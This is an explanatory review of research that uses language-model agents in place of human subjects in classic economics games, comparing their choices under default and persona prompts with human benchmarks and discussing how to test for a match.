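# Replicating altruism and fairness experiments with language model agents

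## The games, the human results and what counts as a replication

For several decades economists have studied altruism and fairness by having strangers play short games for real money. The games are simple, and people regularly play them differently from someone who only wants to earn as much as possible. Since 2022 researchers have run the same games with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in place of human players. The model receives the rules as text, and the researchers treat its reply as a player's move. A model in this role is an agent, and the published human result used for comparison is the human benchmark.

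Simulating human experiments with language models goes back to Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, which first circulated in 2022, and to a 2023 draft by the economist John Horton that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Horton's draft has since become Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. The main attraction of simulated experiments is that they take minutes and cost very little, so a researcher could try dozens of designs before paying any human subjects. This only helps if the agents resemble people in the respect that matters for the design, and there are several ways to define that resemblance.

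### The five games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money (the endowment) and chooses how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators give about 28% of the endowment on average, although 36% of them give nothing. Giving falls by about half when the procedure hides each dictator's choice even from the experimenter, so the 28% average applies to ordinary laboratory conditions and may not generalize far beyond them.

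In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum (the "pie"), and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed shares; if not, both get nothing. A selfish responder takes any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. But across 75 results from 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, found an average offer of 40% of the pie and a rejection rate of 16%. Responders reject less often when the share is larger and when the pie is larger. They reject more often under the "strategy method", where they state in advance what they would do with each possible offer.

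The 16% rejection rate depends on the offers people make, so comparing it with agents' rejection rates requires care. If proposers always offered half, responders would reject almost no offers, however strict they were about low ones.

In the trust game, an investor sends any part of an endowment to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee then returns as much or as little as they like. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor sends nothing. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent half of their endowment and trustees returned about 37% of what they had available. With a multiplier of three, an investor who sends 10 points gives the trustee 30 and gets about 11 back, a small gain.

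The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of *n* players receives an endowment of *E* points and contributes some number *g* of them to a common pot. Every point in the pot then pays *m* points to every player, whether or not that player contributed:

payoff = *E* − *g* + *m* × (sum of all contributions)

Here *m* is below 1 and *n* × *m* is above 1. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used four players, 20 points each and *m* = 0.4. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 points and each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the pot holds 60 and each player gets 24 from it. The free-rider then has 20 + 24 = 44 and the others have 24. Each contributed point lowers the contributor's earnings by 0.6 points and raises the group's total by 0.6. So a selfish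 player contributes nothing whatever the others do, and four selfish players end up with 20 each when they could have had 32.

People's contributions start near half of the endowment and decline over repeated rounds. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran Fehr and Gächter's version with agents and took 50% in the first round and 15% in the tenth as the human benchmark. In Fehr and Gächter's own sessions, between 53% and 75% of the subjects contributed nothing in the last of ten rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation. Conditional cooperators contribute more when others do, but many want to contribute a little less than the others, which lowers the average over successive rounds. When Fehr and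 Gächter let players pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions held at between 50% and 95% of the endowment.

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest version of the same conflict. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets *R*, and if both defect, each gets *P*. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Bin Tareaf set these to 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player gets more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

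Many people cooperate anyway, even in anonymous games that they play only once. Published cooperation rates range from 5% to 97%, and differences in payoffs explain part of that range. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that in one-shot games the risk a cooperator runs, measured as (*P* − *S*)/*P*, best explains the differences. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that this effect disappeared when they dropped the games in Mengel's data that break the usual conditions on the payoffs. In their own experiments with 1,993 people, only the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, (*R* − *P*)/*R*, reliably raised cooperation. For agents, Bin Tareaf took a target range of 20% to 50% from Mengel's survey, which is a much looser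 target than the averages for the other four games.

### Two formulas for caring about other people

Economists explain these results with social preferences, meaning that players care about other people's payoffs as well as their own. Two formulas recur in the work on agents. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality, and dislike it more when they are on the losing side. For two players:

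*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The player tries to maximize utility, *U*. The player's own payoff is *x* and the other player's is *y*. The term max(*y* − *x*, 0) is the amount by which the player is behind, or zero if the player is not behind, and *a* is the utility lost for each point of that gap. The last term does the same for being ahead, with *b* as the utility lost per point. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is no larger than *a* and lies between 0 and 1.

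The formula gives a reason to turn down free money. Take a pie of size 1 and an offer *s* of less than half. A responder who accepts gets *s* while the proposer gets 1 − *s*, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s* and has a utility of *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). Rejection leaves both players with nothing, which is equal, and so has a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts when *s* ≥ *a*(1 − 2*s*). Collecting the terms in *s* gives *s*(1 + 2*a*) ≥ *a*, or

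*s* ≥ *a* / (1 + 2*a*)

A responder with *a* = 0 accepts any offer. The smallest share the responder accepts is a quarter of the pie when *a* = 0.5 and a third when *a* = 1. This threshold stays below one half for any *a*, so such a responder never rejects an equal split.

Fehr and Schmidt's model has more trouble explaining the dictator game. Giving away a point leaves the dictator with one point less and narrows the gap between the players by two. A dictator with *b* above one half therefore keeps giving until the split is equal, and one with *b* below one half gives nothing. Only a dictator with *b* of exactly one half could give 28%. On this account, the human average has to come from a mixture of people who behave quite differently.

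In the public goods game, the same preferences can produce conditional cooperation. The version for larger groups averages the two inequality terms over the other players. If the other three contribute everything, a player who holds back one point gains 0.6 points and ends up one point ahead of each of them, so a player with *b* above 0.6 contributes in full. The same player contributes nothing if the others contribute nothing, because contributing would lose money and leave the player behind them.

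Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin suggested a different formula in 2002, with a weight on the other player's payoff:

*U* = (1 − *w*) × *x* + *w* × *y*

The weight *w* equals ρ (rho) when the player is ahead and σ (sigma) when the player is behind. If the other player has misbehaved earlier in the game, *w* drops by θ (theta), which represents the wish to retaliate. Setting ρ = *b* and σ = −*a* gives back the Fehr–Schmidt formula for two players. But a player with a positive σ will give up money to help someone who is already better off, because this raises the total, and a Fehr–Schmidt player never does this.

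Suppose player B must choose either 400 for A and 600 for B, or 700 for A and 300 for B. B's utility is 600 − 200ρ in the first case and 300 + 400σ in the second. A selfish B, with both weights at zero, takes the 600. With both weights at one half, B cares only about the total, which is 1,000 either way, and so is indifferent. Researchers can use the two formulas to tell an agent what to care about and to work out what it should do if it follows the instruction.

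### How a model becomes a subject

The researcher writes out the rules, the payoffs and the possible moves, and asks the agent to choose. A default agent gets only this prompt. An instructed agent also gets a persona, which is text describing what it cares about, who it is or how it should play. Horton and colleagues, for example, used "You only care about your own payoff." A program then extracts the move from the reply.

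A language model produces text one small piece at a time, computing a probability for every candidate piece. A setting called temperature controls how the program draws from those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it draws in the proportions the model computed. Lower temperatures favour the more likely candidates, and near 0 the same prompt gives almost the same answer every time. Horton and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and Bin Tareaf used 0.7.

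Researchers usually repeat each condition many times, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. This is an advantage over human subjects, because researchers can test the same agent on every version of an experiment without earlier versions influencing its choices, whereas a person would soon notice what the experimenter was changing. In a game of several rounds, however, the researcher must include the earlier rounds in each new prompt, because the agent has no other record of them.

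Aher and colleagues' ultimatum game is a simple example of the procedure. Each prompt described a proposer with $10 and a responder, gave them names such as Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang, stated an offer, and stopped just before the responder's decision. The researchers read the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" directly instead of drawing thousands of samples. They covered every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and 10,000 pairs of names. Before looking at any results, they adjusted the wording until nearly all of the probability fell on the two valid answers. This is a sensible precaution, because a researcher who adjusts a prompt while watching the outcome can steer it toward the one they want.

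With the largest model that Aher and colleagues tried on the ultimatum game, acceptance rose with the offer much as it does among people. Simulated responders almost always accepted half or more of the $10 and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The smaller models accepted insulting and generous offers at the same rate. Acceptance also varied with the players' names. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Human studies of gender in this game disagree too much to show whether that gap is realistic. Aher and colleagues wrote new material for their other three experiments, on grammar, obedience and general knowledge, in case the models had seen the originals in training. But they ran the ultimatum game in its standard form, so some of the match with human results could come from the model reproducing results it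 had memorised in training.

Human subjects normally take home what they win, but agents earn nothing, and a payoff such as "You receive 20 points" is only text in a prompt. Every other player in an agent experiment is also simulated. Such details affect how people play. Johnson and Mislin found that investors in the trust game send different amounts depending on whether payment is random and whether the other player is simulated.

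Running one model a hundred times is not the same as sampling a hundred people. When Horton and colleagues asked agents with different political personas to judge the fairness of a price rise, about half of the combinations of persona and price produced the same answer in all 100 runs. Even when the answers vary, the variation comes from random draws from one set of probabilities. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the model responds to that prompt, but they add no information about how people differ from one another, so an error bar calculated over runs doesn't measure those differences. Changing the names, the personas or the model does add variety, but only a comparison with human data can show whether it resembles the variety among people.

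### What agents can get right

The direction of an effect is the easiest result to match. A main effect is the average change in behaviour when the experimenter changes one feature, such as the size of an offer, and agents match its direction if their behaviour moves the same way as people's. Aher and colleagues' largest model passes this test, but the small ones fail it. An effect can only go up or down, so a model that responds to the change at all has a fair chance of matching the direction by luck. It can also match the direction but be far off on the effect size, which is the size of the difference between conditions, often measured relative to the spread of responses.

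Agreement in level means that the agents' average is close to the human average, so agents in the dictator game give about 28%. This matters to anyone who wants to predict an amount. But agents can match the average without matching the distribution of human choices. *The determinants of trust*, a study of large representative samples in six countries, reports that investors in the trust game sent an average of 6 of their 10 units. Forty per cent of them sent exactly 5, and another 28% sent all 10. A set of agents that all sent 6 would have the same average.

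The spread of choices is therefore a separate question. It can be compared using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one histogram would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Aher and colleagues found an extreme lack of spread in their general-knowledge experiment. People's guesses vary widely, but with some newer models, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminium.

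Change over time also matters in games with several rounds. In the public goods game, human contributions decline over the rounds, and first-round contributions of half the endowment could be followed by any pattern.

An interaction effect is the amount by which one feature's effect depends on the level of another. Gächter and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments probably show one in people. A larger temptation to defect, (*T* − *R*)/*T*, reduced cooperation among people who played eight games with different payoffs, but had no significant effect among people who played only one. Because this comparison is between two separate experiments, it suggests an interaction but doesn't directly measure it. Agents that became less cooperative under temptation in both settings would reproduce the main effect but not its dependence on experience.

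### Testing for a match

Most statistical tests are designed to detect differences, so they are poor tools for showing agreement. Suppose ten runs of a model produce an average ultimatum offer of 43%, with so much variation that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 50%. An ordinary test finds no significant difference from the human figure of 40%, but only because there is too little data to detect one. A researcher who wanted the two to "agree" could get that result by running fewer trials.

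An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher fixes a margin in advance, say five percentage points either side of the human figure, and must then show that the difference lies inside it. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the agents are below the margin and one to rule out that they are above it. With each test at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must fit within the margin. The small set of runs in the example would fail. A larger set with the same average and an interval from 42% to 44% would pass, although the difference would be significant in an ordinary test. Bin Tareaf publicly deposited the following margins before the first run.

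| Game | Quantity | Human benchmark | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | share given | 28% | ±5 points |
| Ultimatum | share offered | 40% | ±5 points |
| Trust | share sent | 50% | ±7 points |
| Trust | share returned | 37% | ±7 points |
| Public goods | contribution, round 1 | 50% | ±10 points |
| Public goods | contribution, round 10 | 15% | ±10 points |

The prisoner's dilemma has no margin, only the corridor of 20% to 50%.

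The test treats the human benchmark as one exact number, but human results vary between experiments. Investors in the six-country study sent an average of 60% of their endowment. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, two experiments with human players produced averages of 29% and 38%. All three averages fall outside the seven-point margin around 50%, so these human groups would have failed the test that Bin Tareaf set for agents. An agent that fails the test is some distance from the average human result, but it may still be well within the range of human results.

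## Agents told what to care about or how to play

When a researcher writes an agent's preferences into the prompt, anyone can work out what a player with those preferences should choose and compare it with the agent's choice. Horton and colleagues made this comparison with six dictator games from Charness and Rabin's 2002 study. In these games the dictator, person B, chooses between two fixed pairs of payoffs, each with one amount for person A and another for B, instead of dividing a sum freely.

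Horton and colleagues wrote three personas. One cared only about fairness between the players, one only about their combined payoff, and one only about its own payoff. They ran each persona on four models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, Meta's Llama-3-70B and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek), and each agent played each game 100 times.

In the game labelled Barc2, B chooses between (400, 400) and (750, 375), with A's payoff listed first. The second option gives A 350 more points and B 25 fewer. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should choose the first option, because 400 is more than 375. An agent that cares only about the total should choose the second, because 1,125 is more than 800. The fairness agent should choose the first, where the gap between the players is zero instead of 375. Barc2 therefore can't distinguish the selfish agent from the fair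 one, although Barc8 can.

| Game | First option (A, B) | Second option (A, B) | Own payoff only | Total only | Fairness only | People choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | first | second | first | 52% |
| Barc8 | 300, 600 | 700, 500 | first | second | second | 67% |
| Berk23 | 800, 200 | 0, 0 | first | first | second | 100% |

The agents made the expected choice almost every time. One exception was Berk23, where the fairness agents on DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not choose (0, 0). Taken literally, their persona requires B to give up a combined 1,000 points and leave both players with nothing. A Fehr–Schmidt player with *a* above one third would also choose (0, 0), since B's utility from (800, 200) is 200 − 600*a*. None of Charness and Rabin's subjects chose it, so the agents that departed from their persona were closer to human behaviour than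 the others.

Default agents chose quite differently from people, even though the 2002 paper was almost certainly in all four models' training data. Llama-3-70B leaned towards its own payoff and the other three models towards the larger total. Each model was also fairly consistent, whereas people disagreed with one another. People split 52 to 48 in Barc2, so a model that always picks the same option differs from about half of them whichever option it picks. A later section covers how Horton and colleagues then mixed the three personas in proportions fitted to the human choices.

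### Political personas and the price of a snow shovel

A model told "You only care about your own payoff" can work out its choice in all these games by arithmetic, but one told "You are a socialist" has to supply what a socialist would think. Horton and colleagues used political personas of this kind to rerun a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. The survey described a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. About 82% of respondents called this unfair or very unfair.

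The agents ran on GPT-4, and each had one of six political personas, from socialist to libertarian. The new price was $16, $20, $40 or $100. The agents answered 100 times for each of the 24 combinations of persona and price, giving 2,400 responses. Agents further to the right found the price rises more acceptable, and agents in general found larger rises less fair. Even a few conservative agents objected to the $100 price.

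The agents' political persona affected their fairness ratings far more than the price did. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair), socialist agents rated the same price increase about 2.3 points lower than libertarian agents did. Raising the new price from $16 to $100 lowered the rating by only about half a point. Persona alone accounted for 80% of the variation in ratings, and price alone for 4%.

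There is little human data to check this against. The original survey described only the rise to $20, and Kahneman and his co-authors said little about their respondents except that they lived in Toronto and Vancouver. Left-leaning agents always called that rise unfair, and Horton and colleagues suggest that respondents from two big Canadian cities may have leaned left too, but this is a guess. They also warn that a model that represents a social identity poorly may produce a caricature. A gap of 2.3 points on a scale that spans only three looks somewhat like caricature, although the order of the personas mostly stayed the same when the question was reworded or translated.

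### Characters in play

Instructions have not always worked. Phelps and Russell (2024) point out in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* that only the newer versions of GPT-3 in Horton's 2023 draft responded to the personas at all. Their own experiments used three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. They wrote personas that describe a character without mentioning payoffs, so that they could use the same text in different games. They tested altruistic, cooperative, competitive, selfish and control groups, with three personas in each. The altruistic group included "a selfless philanthropist" and the competitive group "a ruthless equities trader", while the control group had neutral text such as "You are a helpful assistant" or no text at all. Phelps and Russell also varied details such as capital letters and the labels of the options, which gave them 450 simulated participants.

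| Persona group | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The groups come in the same order in both games, which is good evidence that the model connected the descriptions with the right kind of behaviour. The levels are harder to interpret. Altruistic agents usually gave exactly half and didn't give significantly more than cooperative agents, possibly because the dictator game's instructions told every agent that the object was to earn money for itself, which contradicts an altruistic persona.

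The agents played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat (copying the agent's previous move). Phelps and Russell had predicted that selfish agents would hardly cooperate with any partner, but in two of the three model versions, selfish agents cooperated more with partners that cooperated. They had also predicted that altruistic agents would keep cooperating even with a partner that always defected. Only those run on the latest version came close, cooperating at least 75% of the time with every partner. The same persona therefore produced different strategies in different versions of one model. Phelps and Russell compared the agents with their own predictions, not with selfish or altruistic people, so the study can't show whether 41% is a realistic rate for selfish people.

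In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023), two GPT-4 agents played five rounds of the ultimatum game against each other, with $100 at stake in each round. Guo asked both to pretend to be a human concerned with payoff maximization and strategic thinking, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness" to each agent's list. Neither agent knew the other's persona. Each pairing played 100 games.

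Fair proposers offered about $40 on average and selfish ones about $30. Fair responders rejected 18% of the offers from selfish proposers, while selfish responders rejected less than 1% of the offers from fair ones. No pairing matched people on both the average offer and the rejection rate. Guo notes that the $40 matches the human average offer and that the 18% is close to the human rejection rate of 16%, but these figures come from different pairings. When both agents were fair, offers averaged $40 and only 4% were rejected. The 18% rejection rate came with offers averaging $31.

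The timing of the rejections also raises doubts. Across all 400 games, responders rejected two offers in the first round, 72 in the third and one in the last. Guo had asked the agents to explain each decision, and all 72 explanations from the third round mentioned the hope of a better offer later. By then the agents had usually seen the offers shrink, and two rounds remained in which they could get a better one. These agents used rejection as a bargaining tactic. People also reject low offers in single-round games, where rejection can't bring a better offer, and a Fehr–Schmidt responder would do so too. By contrast, the agents accepted 322 offers of $30 or less in the last two rounds. They may have behaved this way because Guo told even the fair agents to maximize their payoff.

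Guo also ran a five-round prisoner's dilemma. Two fair agents cooperated 99% of the time and two selfish agents 9% of the time. When a fair agent met a selfish one, the overall cooperation rate was 19%. The fair agent almost always cooperated in the first round, but after it cooperated and its partner defected, it cooperated in the next round only 2% of the time.

It is fairly clear what a selfish player would offer, but much less clear what one would accept. Guo's selfish responders accepted nearly everything, as a player who only wants money should. But Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, expected a "greedy" responder to refuse even an equal split and hold out for more than half. Their agents played five rounds of the ultimatum game over $1, and each player wrote a strategy before the first round. In one version, two separate agents played, each told only its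 own character. In the other, a single model wrote both strategies and then all the moves.

With GPT-4, Sreedhar and Chilton counted 87.5% of the 40 runs with separate agents as consistent with human behaviour, compared with 50% when one model played both sides. The gap was widest when both players were greedy, at 80% against 10%. The single model often left a strategy incomplete. For example, it planned what a greedy proposer should do after a rejection but omitted what to do after an acceptance. Sreedhar and Chilton think that writing two strategies at once was too difficult for one model. Simulations of a game between two characters will probably work better if each character has its own agent.

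Sreedhar and Chilton drew on human studies to set a wide range of acceptable moves for each character, so the figure of 87.5% doesn't mean that the agents matched a distribution of human choices. A fair proposer could offer anything from 40 to 60 cents in the first round, and a greedy one anything below 50. Only responders had strategies that failed to fit their character. In the paper's example, a greedy responder planned to accept offers above 40 cents. An economist would call that too demanding for a purely selfish player, so some of these errors may only reflect a disagreement about what greed means.

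### Stated reasons and actual choices

Responders also caused the problem in a much larger experiment from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and its partners, *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents personas at five levels of the "Dark Factor" of personality, a measure of how far someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. The lowest level described someone who puts fairness and cooperation ahead of personal gain, and the highest described someone ruthless who may enjoy the suffering of others. The experiment tested 17 openly available models in a single-round ultimatum game over €40. Proposers chose between an equal split and keeping €32, and responders accepted or rejected an offer of €8.

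The proposers followed their personas. The share who offered an equal split fell from 91% at the lowest level of the trait to 17% at the highest. Among people who had filled in a questionnaire on the same trait and played the same game, it fell from 90% to 34%, so the trait affected the agents' offers in the same direction as people's, but more strongly.

Responders showed no such trend. They accepted the €8 in 69% of cases at the lowest level, 92% at the middle level and 75% at the highest. Yet the one- or two-sentence justifications that agents gave with their decisions changed steadily in both roles. Across both roles, the share that mentioned "fairness" fell from 89% at the lowest level to 9% at the highest, while the share that mentioned "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. A researcher who read only the justifications would conclude that the personas had worked on responders too. Guo's explanations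 also call for caution, since an agent can give a suitable reason that has little to do with its choice.

Responders' behaviour differed greatly between models, although Ferraz and colleagues describe it as flat. Five models accepted every offer at every personality level. In others, acceptance rose or fell with the personality level, and these changes partly cancelled out in the averages. The model an agent ran on explained 42% of the variation in responders' decisions, and the personality level explained 4%. For proposers, the personality level explained 37%.

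The agents' average acceptance rate was 80%, almost the same as the 81% that Ferraz and colleagues report for people. This match deserves little weight, because they describe the human responders inconsistently. They write in the introduction that people with darker personalities accept unfair offers more often, but report in the results that such people accept far less often. The rise and fall in the agents' acceptance rate fits neither description.

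Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality affects choices less when the payoffs are explicit, as they are for a responder choosing between €8 and nothing. The personas may also have given responders conflicting reasons. A ruthless person has a reason to take the money, but someone who enjoys other people's suffering has a reason to reject the offer and leave the proposer with nothing. A person devoted to fairness might reject a greedy offer as punishment, while a person who avoids harming others would accept it.

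Ferraz and colleagues also tested five of the models after spelling out what each personality implied for the decision. For example, they told selfish responders that €8 is better than €0. Acceptance now tended to rise with the personality level, but all five models moved further from the human acceptance rates. A small check with the newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 gave even more extreme results. As proposers, both models always split equally at the two lowest levels and never did at the three highest, and GPT-5.1 accepted every offer as a responder.

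### Is it only obedience?

One objection to all these experiments is that an agent told to be fair, and then acting fairly, shows only that it can follow instructions. This is correct for the Charness–Rabin personas, because the instruction and the payoffs together determine the choice. Near-perfect adherence shows that the model can read the rules and compare numbers, but it shows nothing about people. Horton and colleagues acknowledge that economists have the same complaint about computer simulations in general, that the researcher programs the agents and then reports what they do.

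They reply that researchers can influence an agent but don't control it directly, because the underlying model determines what it does. They also describe personas like theirs as economic theory written out as instructions, which suggests a second answer. Theorists also begin by specifying what players care about. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, players' dislike of inequality is an assumption, not a finding, and it was useful because it implied other behavior, such as rejected offers and conditional cooperation. If a persona is the same sort of assumption, researchers learn from what the agent does in games where the persona doesn't already contain the answer.

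Horton and colleagues also ran Charness and Rabin's two-stage games. In one, player A can take a certain 500 or let player B decide whether A gets 800 or nothing. The instruction "You only care about your own payoff" doesn't determine A's choice, because the better option depends on what B is likely to do. An agent playing A has to combine the instruction with some expectation about how other players behave, and that expectation comes from the model.

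Guo's ultimatum games produced two results of this kind, which do not restate the prompt and which researchers could test on people. No instruction mentioned the trend of the offers, but fair responders facing selfish proposers rejected 37% of offers that were lower than the previous one and only 4% of offers that were higher. Part of this gap must arise because reduced offers are smaller, but Guo cites an experiment in which people also reacted to such changes. Proposers did not know which responders were selfish, but they ended up offering them about $2 less, probably because selfish responders accepted more often and proposers tended to lower their offer after an acceptance.

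The comparison with economic theory is weaker when nobody can see how the agent got from the assumption to the choice. In a theory, this step is a derivation that readers can check for mistakes. An agent's choice comes from a model whose workings are mostly opaque, so a surprising result could come from the assumption, the model's training, or an error. Guo found such an error among agents that cooperated in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when cooperating could not earn them anything in future rounds. Some of them reasoned that defecting might provoke the other player to defect in the same round, which is impossible when both players choose at the same time.

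Horton and colleagues recommend trying an instruction first in simple games where the right answer is known. This would catch a model that ignores its persona, as early versions of GPT-3 did, but might miss a persona that works in one role and fails in another. In the Karlsruhe experiment, agents followed their personalities closely as proposers but unreliably as responders in the same game. If a persona improves the match with human choices, that still doesn't show that people have the motive it describes, an inference Horton and colleagues say is too strong for now.

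## How agents divide money when given no preference

Default agents show how a model plays when given no preference. Many later studies build on *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the five games described earlier and a "bomb" game that measures risk-taking. Each model played each role in 30 separate sessions. The human data came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played the same games on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments.

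### A Turing test for choices

Mei and colleagues adapted Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person, by using a calculation instead of an interrogator. For a given game and role, they drew one of the chatbot's choices and one human choice at random, then looked up how common each was among people. The more common choice won, and equally common choices tied. They repeated the draw thousands of times and compared the chatbot's record with that of one random person against another.

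In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, about 45.1% of people cooperated, so defecting was the more typical human choice. GPT-4 cooperated 91.7% of the time. It could win only by defecting when the human cooperated, which happens in 0.083 × 0.451 = 3.8% of comparisons. It lost when it cooperated and the human defected, which happens in 0.917 × 0.549 = 50.3%. The rest were ties. A random person would win about 25% of comparisons and lose about 25%, so GPT-4 clearly failed in this game.

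As the proposer in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered exactly half every time. Each draw compared GPT-4's offer with a person's, and the offer more common among people won. Half was the most common human offer, so GPT-4 tied in 34% of draws and won the other 66%. An agent that always makes the most common choice therefore does better on this test than a real person, even though it shows none of the variation in human offers. Mei and colleagues point this out, and add that an interrogator who also knew how the chatbot played would identify it every time.

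Averaged over all the games, GPT-4 won 45% of draws and lost 31%, so it passed. GPT-3.5 won 30% and lost 45%, so it failed. GPT-4 did badly in the prisoner's dilemma and also as the investor in the trust game, where it lost 65% of draws. As the investor, it usually sent half of its money, but the students tended to send much less or much more. Half is also the average in Johnson and Mislin's survey of trust games, so an agent can match a human average and still fail this test.

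*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, ran the Turing test on five newer models and measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's choices and people's. Llama 3.1 did best in the Turing test, but its choices were the second furthest of the five from the human distribution. Of all the versions tested, an old version of GPT-3.5 came closest to people, with more varied choices. GPT-3.5 was the model that had failed the original test.

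### The weight on the other player

Mei and colleagues also looked for the preferences that would best explain the choices. They used a simple formula:

*U* = *b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

This is Charness and Rabin's formula with a single fixed weight, *b*, which is unrelated to the *b* in Fehr and Schmidt's model. For each value of *b*, Mei and colleagues calculated the best expected result against human partners and how far the actual choices fell short of it. The average squared shortfall was smallest at *b* = 0.5 for both chatbots, meaning equal weight on the two payoffs, and at *b* = 0.6 for people.

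The equal weighting is less informative than it sounds because it averages over games that GPT-4 played quite differently. In the dictator game the total is fixed, so a player who weights both payoffs equally (*b* = 0.5) is indifferent between all splits, and the formula can't explain why GPT-4 always gave exactly half. (A version with square roots of the payoffs does favour the equal split.) In the ultimatum game the best fit was *b* = 1, which is purely selfish. GPT-4's equal offers protected it against people who might reject a smaller offer, and as a responder it most often said it would accept $1 out of $100. Fewer than a fifth of people would accept so little.

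### Offers from 7% to 68%

Newer models differ from one another far more than those two chatbots did. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave six models a short description of the ultimatum game with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. They also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a human, and whether the other player was a human or an AI. As responders, the models stated the smallest share they would accept. The table shows averages over all versions of the prompt.

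| Model | Average offer | Change in offer when the stake rises tenfold | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 7.5% | no clear change | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 23.2% | +5.7 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 33.1% | −5.1 points | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 44.1% | −9.3 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 62.3% | −5.5 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 67.9% | −13.2 points | 36.3% |

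Only Llama 3.3 came near the human average of 40%, with an average offer of 44%. The match was accidental, because that average combines very different offers. At $10, the model offered roughly 90% when playing for itself and 20% when advising a human. Bin Tareaf likewise found that only one of twelve models matched the human average offer. Repeated runs of the same prompt varied little, so Araujo and Uhlig, who began with 100 runs for each version, settled on 50.

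Four of the six models offered a smaller share when more money was at stake, as people do. For Llama 3.2, the fitted share fell from 83% of $10 to about 44% of $10,000. Gemma 3 offered a larger share as the stakes rose, and GPT-5 mini hardly changed the share it offered.

The two most generous models gave away more than half, which people seldom do. Araujo and Uhlig found that many of the reasons the models gave with their offers treated generosity as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a human to keep $1 and offer $9 to make acceptance more likely. This is poor reasoning if the aim is to earn money, because a Fehr–Schmidt responder never rejects an equal split, so offering more than half doesn't make acceptance any more likely. The models also offered more than they demanded as responders. Llama 3.2 offered 68% on average but would have accepted 36%. As in the experiments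 with personas, the stated reasons may have had little to do with how the model arrived at the number.

### Generosity or fear of rejection

An ultimatum offer alone can't show whether a proposer is generous, because someone who cares only about money may still offer 40% if they expect lower offers to be rejected. Recipients in the dictator game can't reject the split, so fear of rejection can't explain what a dictator gives. If the same player offers more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, the difference is the strategic part of the offer. Engel's average of 28% for dictators and Oosterbeek and colleagues' 40% for proposers suggest a gap of about 12 points in people, although the two figures come from different sets of experiments.

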